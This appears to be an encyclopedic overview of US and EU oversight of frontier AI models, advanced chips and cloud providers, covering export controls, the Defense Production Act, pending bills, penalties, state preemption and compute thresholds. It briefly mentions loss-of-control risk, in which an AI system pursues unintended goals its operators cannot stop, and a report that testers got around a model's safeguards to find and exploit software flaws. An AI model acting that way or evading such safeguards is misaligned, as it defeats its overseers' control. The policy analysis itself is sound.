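# Regulatory oversight of frontier AI models, advanced chips and cloud compute providers

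## Why regulators look at models, chips and cloud computing together

Regulatory oversight of frontier AI is government supervision of the most capable AI models and of the computing hardware that developers need to build them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. A few firms design and make the chips, and cloud companies own many of the chips and rent them out. A government can therefore place legal duties on the developer, the chip seller or the cloud company. The United States has done some of each, mostly under separate rules written for different reasons. A Senate bill of December 2024, S. 5616, would have joined all three in one scheme under an office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed without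 a vote.

### What training a model involves

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. The weights start out close to random. Training software runs a passage of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. The developer then refines the model with smaller rounds of training, for instance on human ratings of its answers, and releases it. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

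Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Two measures of compute are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations per second measures the speed of a chip or data centre.

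A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, close to the speed of the Nvidia H100 widely used for training in 2023 and 2024, performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations in a day. A training run of 10^26 operations would take one such chip more than a million days. At full speed, 20,000 chips would finish in 58 days and 40,000 in 29, but the training compute would be 10^26 operations in either case. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Laws therefore measure a model in total operations and a data centre in operations per second. A slower data centre can still produce a very large model if it runs for longer.

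According to Sastry and colleagues, the computing power used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more and connecting more chips. They did this because more compute produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size increase. These curves are less useful for predicting particular skills, which can appear suddenly. A regulator who knows a model's training compute can therefore guess whether it is among the more capable ones, but cannot tell from that figure whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

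### How chips reach developers

A company, most often Nvidia, designs the chip, and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures it. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC of Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Server makers install the finished chips in servers, commonly eight to a unit, with memory and networking. The servers then go to the data centre's owner.

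Some developers, such as Google and Meta, own their data centres. Most rent from an infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider, a cloud company that supplies processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the large upfront cost of data centres and to economies of scale. At the time, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the market outside China, and the leading developers were either part of one of these companies or in partnership with at least one of them. OpenAI was partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic with both Amazon and Google.

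Information about a single training run is spread across several firms. The chip seller knows who bought the hardware, but often not who ends up using it. The cloud company knows which customer used how many chips and for how long. Heim and colleagues judge that it could probably also use billing and technical data it already collects to work out whether a job was a large training run, but that without access to the customer's code it could not tell what data went into the model or which safety tests the developer ran. Only the developer knows those things, and it has reasons to present them favourably. A regulator that supervises only one of the three has little to check that firm's account against. When a company trains models in its own data centres, there is no separate cloud provider to supply information. Heim and colleagues would count such in-house supply as cloud provision too, so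 that a company could not avoid a duty by not treating its own laboratory as a customer.

### The argument for controlling computing power

Of the three inputs, Sastry and colleagues consider computing power the easiest to govern, and they give four reasons.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips in 2023. Each eight-chip unit draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such facilities need grid connections and building permits, and they are visible in satellite images. However, the images don't show what the machines are doing, and most large data centres are full of ordinary servers. An owner could also hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, at a cost.

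Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users cannot have the same processing time at once. By contrast, anyone can copy algorithms and data at almost no cost once they are published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Inspectors can measure computing power by counting chips and checking their published specifications for speed, memory and connections. No such measure exists for the talent of a research team. Counting the operations in a past training run is harder, and in 2024 the methods were not yet fully standardised.

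Few firms make advanced chips. In 2020 TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and finer, and Samsung held the rest. According to estimates from the following years, Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip on which developers train most models. New entrants could not quickly change this, because ASML's chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

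All four are empirical premises, which later sections test. For example, they check excludability against the record of smuggled chips, and countability against attempts to verify what developers report. Even if all four hold, they describe hardware, whereas the harm that worries regulators comes from models. The link between hardware and models is strong during training and weak afterwards. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a finished model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and a thief can copy the weights as a file. They conclude that rules on the use of models cannot be enough by themselves, and that supervision has to begin during development, when the developer needs a building full of equipment.

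The objections are serious, and a paper by Sastry and colleagues, with five OpenAI employees among its nineteen authors at the time, sets out most of them. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold becomes less meaningful over time. Specialised models, in biology for instance, may be dangerous at a small fraction of frontier scale. Reports to a government about who is training what would attract spies. A licence for large-scale computing could shield the biggest companies from competition. Export controls give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry. Critics of the US controls pointed to the 7-nanometre chip in Huawei's phones in 2023, while defenders replied that China had been pursuing independence in chips long before. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone and periodically revisiting the list of controlled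 hardware. This addresses overreach better than it addresses small, dangerous models, which regulators cannot identify from computing power.

### Two aims and two tools

Governments have two aims in regulating this hardware. One is to prevent a catastrophe, caused either by misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a weapon, or by loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. The other is to deny advanced AI to rival states, above all China. For example, a Senate resolution that Christopher Coons introduced in November 2025 supports export controls to keep the most advanced chips from adversaries while American companies get the energy, computing power and talent they need, according to a summary by congress.wiki (2025).

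The aim of denying access to advanced computing concerns foreigners who buy chips or rent cloud services, while the aim of preventing catastrophe concerns anyone who trains a sufficiently capable model, and most of those developers are American. A rule that makes cloud companies identify only their foreign customers helps with the first aim but does very little for the safety of a model that a Californian company trains in Texas. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers whose use reaches frontier scale.

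The aims can also conflict. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616, 2024) states both in one sentence: the government should address extreme risks "yet also ensure" that the domestic industry keeps its advantage over foreign adversaries. An office that holds back an American model for safety reasons gives up some of that advantage. The bill's safety tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about uncontrollable AI, had objected to this focus on misuse at an earlier stage. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that increasingly autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well.

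For either aim, a regulator can gather information or stop an activity. Sastry and colleagues call these tools visibility and enforcement, and add a third, allocation, which covers measures such as subsidised computing for universities. A duty to report a training run only provides information, and the developer may carry on once it has sent the report. An export licence requirement or a ban on releasing a model can stop an activity. The tools depend on each other because an agency cannot stop a training run it doesn't know about, and a report changes little if nobody has the power to act on it. Heim and colleagues compare cloud companies to airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and must refuse boarding in certain cases. US policy on cloud computing began with identity checks and record-keeping.

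### How the idea entered US policy

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which targeted foreign "malicious cyber actors" who used American cloud services. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order required the Commerce Department to write rules making cloud companies identify their foreign customers and keep records on them. It also required the department to prepare restrictions on foreign persons and jurisdictions found to be misusing the services.

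Regulators next restricted chips through export law. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and it revised the rules a year later. Researchers soon noticed that a company unable to buy the chips might rent them from a cloud provider, so they proposed that providers check their customers.

President Biden took up that proposal in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which was also the first US measure to address all three points together, though only through reporting requirements. According to Sastry and colleagues, developers had to notify the government when they trained or planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Cloud companies had to report foreign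 customers who used computing on that scale. No publicly known model had reached the general threshold when the order was issued. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Meanwhile, a group of senators had begun to turn the same idea into legislation. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called the first in Congress devoted to extreme AI risks. The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), preserved in AGORA's copy, divided oversight into hardware, development and deployment, and took its threshold from Biden's order. It was stricter than the bill that followed. It would have required developers to notify the government before starting a training run and to obtain a licence before release. Firms selling or renting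 large amounts of hardware would have had to report large purchases and heavy use.

Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024 with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, a group of two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent. The bill dropped the earlier proposal's requirement for notice before training and replaced its licence with a government review before release. Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, promised a "presumption of approval" and quoted Romney's hope that the bill would be "a starting point for discussion". The bill had little time to advance, since the Congress ended two weeks later and Romney retired. The American Institute of Physics's page on the bill, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists its introduction as the only action, and no senator appears to have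 reintroduced it.

Later proposals have focused on developers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 revived some of the tasks in Biden's order, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes its oversight of models as voluntary and short of licensing. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

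The 2024 bill is still a useful guide because it assigned a duty to each kind of company. The table follows the text in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Data centres have their own row because the owner may be a developer, a cloud company or neither.

| Point of control | Who has the duty | What the 2024 bill would have required |
|---|---|---|
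| Model | Developer | Follow federal standards for risk testing and cybersecurity, and report on both; before release, run the government's evaluation and send in the results |
| Chips | Seller of advanced chips | Identify foreign buyers, their owners and the place of use; keep the records; flag sales that could threaten national security |
| Cloud | IaaS provider | Make the same checks on foreign customers, and record their internet addresses |
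| Data centre | Owner of a facility above a set speed | Report the location and the owner's name |

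## Legal powers, the supervising office and penalties

A US agency can give orders to a company only under a statute, and Congress has not yet passed one for supervising frontier AI. Presidents have used older laws instead. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a study for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded that those laws would not let the government track and license the hardware for frontier models, the training of the models and their release. They also rated fifteen authorities by how likely the government was to use them, deliberately including some far-fetched ones, such as the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Export control law, emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act were among the most promising.

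### Export control law

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the United States. Some transfers inside the country also count as exports. If a Californian company gives controlled technology to an engineer who is an Indian citizen, the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to India. BIS normally changes its rules in public, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

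On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person, anywhere, access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Another company had told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. By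 November Anthropic had released a newer version of Fable to the public.

The department had never before used export law to control access to a model, and its legal basis was weak. The letter cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule is an odd basis for a worldwide ban. One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June because it has employees in Canada.

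The central question in the dispute is whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt it. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as one. Fable's users see its replies but never its weights or source code. The rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that BIS published three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under the law. It would have had little need for the bill if BIS already had that power.

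The government could reply that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But this resembles reconstructing source code, which the rules do not treat as a release. Rozenshtein suggests another reply, that a model's instructions for a cyberattack could count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build.

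As currently worded, export law gives BIS a good claim to control the transfer of model weights to foreigners, but a weak claim to control the use of a model that stays on American servers. It doesn't cover an American company that trains a model and offers it only to Americans, however dangerous the model is. It also exempts software that is already widely available, so it probably wouldn't cover weights that a developer has posted for anyone to download.

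### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is better suited to regulating foreign cloud customers. Once a president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the act allows the government to block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Trump's 2021 order on identity checks by cloud companies relied on it, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act requires a foreign party, so it gives the government little power over domestic developers. It also contains the Berman Amendment, which protects the flow of "informational materials" across borders, and Legion LegalTech argues that a model and its answers are such materials. According to War on the Rocks, Legion argues in its complaint that the Anthropic letter "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably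 rest".

A Lawfare analysis examines whether a president could make developers submit models for vetting. It dismisses the emergency powers act and the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president shut down electronic devices in a national emergency. That leaves the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that now covers far more than weapons factories.

Section 705 of that act allows the government to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", but it does not let an agency stop a training run. BIS has mostly used the section to survey industries that matter to defence, and it last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. The reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order relied on the act. Critics objected that a law about production could not support restrictions on an industry. Bullock and colleagues considered the published objections legally dubious, but Trump revoked the order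 before any court decided the matter.

Title I of the act lets the government give its own contracts priority and allocate scarce resources. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Hegseth wanted the company to drop its limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The Biden administration had used the act to collect safety information, but at least in the Pentagon's view, the government could also use it to force a developer to remove a safeguard.

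The act also expires unless Congress renews it. When it lapsed in the autumn of 2025, agencies could no longer issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *defense production act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026, and a House bill, H.R. 7688, would add five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Section 705 is not among the few permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. A reporting system that depends on section 705 would therefore need Congress to keep renewing the act, which removes much of the advantage of avoiding new legislation.

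Bullock and colleagues thought two other tools deserved attention. Agencies can attach safety conditions to federal contracts, but these affect only companies that want the contracts. The Federal Trade Commission can study an industry and act against deceptive business practices, so it might hold a developer to its published safety promises, though it would have less basis to act against a developer that made none.

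None of these laws provides a standing power to require safety tests of an American developer or to hold back a domestic release. In practice the government has had more influence than these laws give it. Trump's June 2026 order did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The letter to Anthropic came ten days after the order. OpenAI then agreed to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, doubts that OpenAI's consent was entirely voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic.

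Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should write a licensing framework with standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a similar framework days before the letter arrived, including protection against political favouritism. A statute would constrain officials as well as companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against a model. Those orders would be the only federal means of restricting a model for imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might not prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received, because the department could again cite foreign military intelligence as its reason.

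### Designing and staffing the office

A new power also needs people who can use it. The 2024 Senate bill would have put a new Under Secretary in charge of its Commerce Department office. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a different plan in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have built on the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department. On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

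| Proposal | Head of the office | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Senate bill | Under Secretary, with Senate confirmation | Up to 50 people hired outside civil-service rules, plus staff on loan from other agencies | 50 million dollars |
| Great American AI Act draft | Director of CAISI, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | Technical experts at salaries above the normal federal scale | 100 million dollars a year, 2027 to 2029 |
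| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | No special hiring powers | No appropriation |

Special hiring rules matter because the office would compete with AI companies for the same engineers, and the federal government hires slowly and pays much less. Staff on loan from other agencies would bring expertise in nuclear and biological weapons. People with that expertise already work elsewhere in government, often with security clearances, and few would leave for a small new agency.

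The FRONTIER Act creates the post of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this officer would write the rules, receive incident reports, keep a register of developers, and license independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that would assess the largest developers. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days, each after public notice and comment. In that time, the Commerce Secretary would also have to appoint an Under Secretary, who would then have to hire staff to draft the rules. With no money in the bill, this timetable isn't believable. The outside assessors would take over some of the technical work, but the office would still need enough expertise to judge whether they were competent or merely compliant.

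Every other Under Secretary in the Commerce Department needs Senate confirmation. Skipping confirmation would fill the post sooner, but senators would lose the chance to question a nominee who would have great influence over a few very rich companies. Sponsors often correct gaps like these as a bill advances, and money usually comes through a separate appropriations law. Still, the Great American AI Act draft had addressed both staff and funding seven weeks earlier.

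Building on CAISI would avoid starting from nothing, but the centre is poorly funded. Congress gave it no more than 10 million dollars for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate Obernolte bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise 20 million a year through 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed 100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The draft act lists at least seventeen duties for the director, from testing foreign models to working on methods for labelling synthetic images, and much of the work would depend on information that companies volunteer.

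CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Both House proposals rely on the Commerce Department for supervision, so a lasting move would remove some of the staff they depend on.

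The centre began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden. By October it had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers than the United States' testing centre, which relies largely on cooperation. Under the EU's AI Act, the office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, though many of them work on other matters, such as research funding and promoting AI in industry.

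### Penalties

Penalties under the older laws vary widely. Wilfully refusing to answer a demand for information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act carries a fine of up to 10,000 dollars, a trivial sum for a frontier developer, and up to a year in prison. A wilful breach of export control law can bring a 1 million dollar fine and 20 years in prison.

The 2024 Senate bill set maximum penalties of 1 million dollars a day and ten years' imprisonment. The FRONTIER Act has civil penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation per day. The maximum rises to 10 million dollars for a company that breaches an emergency order, and a wilful breach is a crime. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

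A flat daily fine takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. For a developer with 50 million dollars in yearly revenue, the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, one violation at the maximum rate would consume a full year's revenue in 50 days. A developer with revenue of 50 billion would pay 365 million for a violation that lasted all year, about 0.7 per cent of its revenue, whereas the European maximum would be 1.5 billion. The American total has no fixed ceiling, however, because it grows with the number of violations. It would therefore depend heavily on whether a court counted a defective safety report as one violation or as twenty. Prison terms fall on the people who made the decision, and the company cannot cover them with its revenue as it could a fine.

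The European Commission imposes its fines itself, and the company can then appeal to the EU's courts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General would have to sue, or the attorney general of a state that had opted in to receive reports. The states' role is a useful safeguard against a federal administration that prefers not to enforce the law. In September 2026, the heads of the biggest AI companies signed a "morally binding" agreement with Trump on controls and outside audits. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the agreement contains no penalties, and companies could apparently choose their own evaluators.

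### The dispute over state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI safety. Congress can preempt (override) such laws with a federal statute, and Republicans have repeatedly tried to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block enforcement of state laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

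The Great American AI Act draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for federal rules, including audits of the leading developers twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates immediately opposed it, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported, and House Democrats opposed it within hours of its release. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

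The FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules on how businesses use AI and control over what state agencies buy. The summary from Trahan's office is less clear about whether existing state laws on the barred subjects would stand. It describes a ban on "new" obligations but names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. Developers and states would both want Congress to settle whether those statutes stand rather than leave the question to a court.

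Supporters of a single national standard want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A developer usually releases the same model in every state, so fifty sets of audits and reporting forms could multiply its costs without making the model safer. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The federal government also has classified knowledge of weapons that state regulators lack. These are good reasons for a national standard, provided that it is applied in practice.

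The opponents' best argument is that the states have acted while Congress hasn't. If preemption took effect as soon as the FRONTIER Act became law, states would lose the power to add protections while the new Under Secretary was still seeking staff and funding. Congress could avoid most of this problem by delaying the preemption clause until the federal rules are in force.

### The bills after the November 2026 elections

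Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act had not cleared committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two committees on the day of introduction, with no later action. The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

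They would do so in a very different Congress, because Democrats won both chambers. An early count in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, gives them 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. President Trump, whose administration prefers light regulation, can still veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes, so on those figures Democrats would be 34 and 12 votes short. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a chance to pass a modest law that both sides could accept. The FRONTIER Act is an obvious candidate because it already has Republican sponsors, but Democrats now have less reason to accept preemption in exchange for its passage.

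Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to question the Commerce Department about its licences for chip sales to China, and to ask what CAISI now tests and whether it has kept enough staff and independence to do that testing.

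## Deciding which AI models are covered

A law on frontier AI has to say which models it applies to, and the word "frontier" has no settled meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions, based variously on how a model compares with the most advanced models of its day, whether it could seriously endanger the public, and how much computing power went into training it. The paper also records the view that frontier AI is just hype. Most legislators have chosen computing power, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

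### The definition in the 2024 Senate bill

According to the bill's official text on GovInfo, the US government's document service, a model had to meet three conditions to count as a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model":

- its training took more than 10^26 operations;
- it was either general-purpose and "able to complete a variety of downstream tasks" or built specifically for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear technology or cyber capabilities;
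- users in the United States could access it.

The 10^26 threshold comes from Biden's 2023 order. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research finding singles out models above that level as likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, mostly defended the same threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. People with other aims choose other figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which four name a training threshold. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and the strictest would license or monitor training from 10^22.

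A specialised model for designing viruses seems to meet the condition on subject matter, but the clause would cover it only if it also used more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, looked in 2025 for biology models above a tenth of that level and found none that developers had disclosed, so the clause would have covered no known biology model. It also left out the small but dangerous specialised models that Sastry and colleagues had warned about.

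The condition on access leaves out a model that a developer keeps for its own use. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company could use its best model internally for months, to write code or design the next model, without deploying it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets. The government could argue that the company's own engineers are "users in the United States", but then the condition would exclude almost no American models, and courts are reluctant to read a clause in a way that gives it no effect.

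The bill also has a drafting problem. It requires a government review before release, but no outside user has access to the model until release, so on a literal reading the model isn't covered when the review is due. The bill defines "developer" to include anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run" of a covered model, which suggests that its drafters meant to include models intended for release, though they should have said so. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem. The text on Representative Trahan's website covers models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer that relies on a model for its own business would struggle to argue that it isn't using the model in commerce.

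The Senate bill also defined "developer" very broadly, to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further for a particular purpose). It set no minimum amount of training and did not exempt small companies. A start-up that downloaded an open model above the threshold and adapted it for law firms would have owed the same duties as the company that built it. According to the bill's opening section, new requirements should not bar new entrants, but this definition works against that aim.

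### Estimating training compute

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state it as:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should count only the active parameters.

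Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is 4 per cent below the American threshold. Suppose the developer then uses a tenth as much compute again on later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. The total becomes 1.056 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act expressly counts later training, so it would cover the model, whereas a law that counted only the original run would exempt it. The 2024 Senate bill referred to the "total quantity of compute power", which probably includes later training but could be disputed.

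A tenth is realistic. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, later training once took about 1 per cent of a model's computing, and by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent. If later training took 20 per cent of the total for the model above, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips reached. At half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, 20,000 H100s would need 112 days for the original run in this example.

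Both methods require deciding which operations count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates its own training text must count the computing used to generate all of it, even text it later discards. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments that only informed its staff, and the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 9.6 × 10^24 operations in good faith, just under the European threshold of 10^25, might have used 1.25 × 10^25.

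The American texts are much less detailed. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computing twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and what should happen if models one day continue learning while people use them. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be above the threshold in Illinois and below it in California. Engineers at a company close to the threshold would also have an incentive to pick the most convenient way of counting.

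### Thresholds and company-size tests

The newer American laws add company size as a second criterion. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has some duties, but the heavier ones apply only if its revenue or AI spending is also high enough.

| Law or bill | Training compute threshold | Company-size test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Senate bill | 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26, including later training | Large: over 50 million dollars in revenue and at least 1 billion in AI development spending. Very large: over 5 billion and at least 10 billion. Both measured over 36 months |
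| California, SB 53 | 10^26, including later training | Over 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26, including later training | Over 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26, including later training | Over 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous calendar year |
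| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | None |

All the American size tests include the revenue of affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid them by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act totals revenue and spending separately over three years, and a developer must meet both conditions to enter a tier. The middle tier's revenue threshold of $50 million over three years is only about $17 million a year, so the spending condition mostly determines which developers enter that tier.

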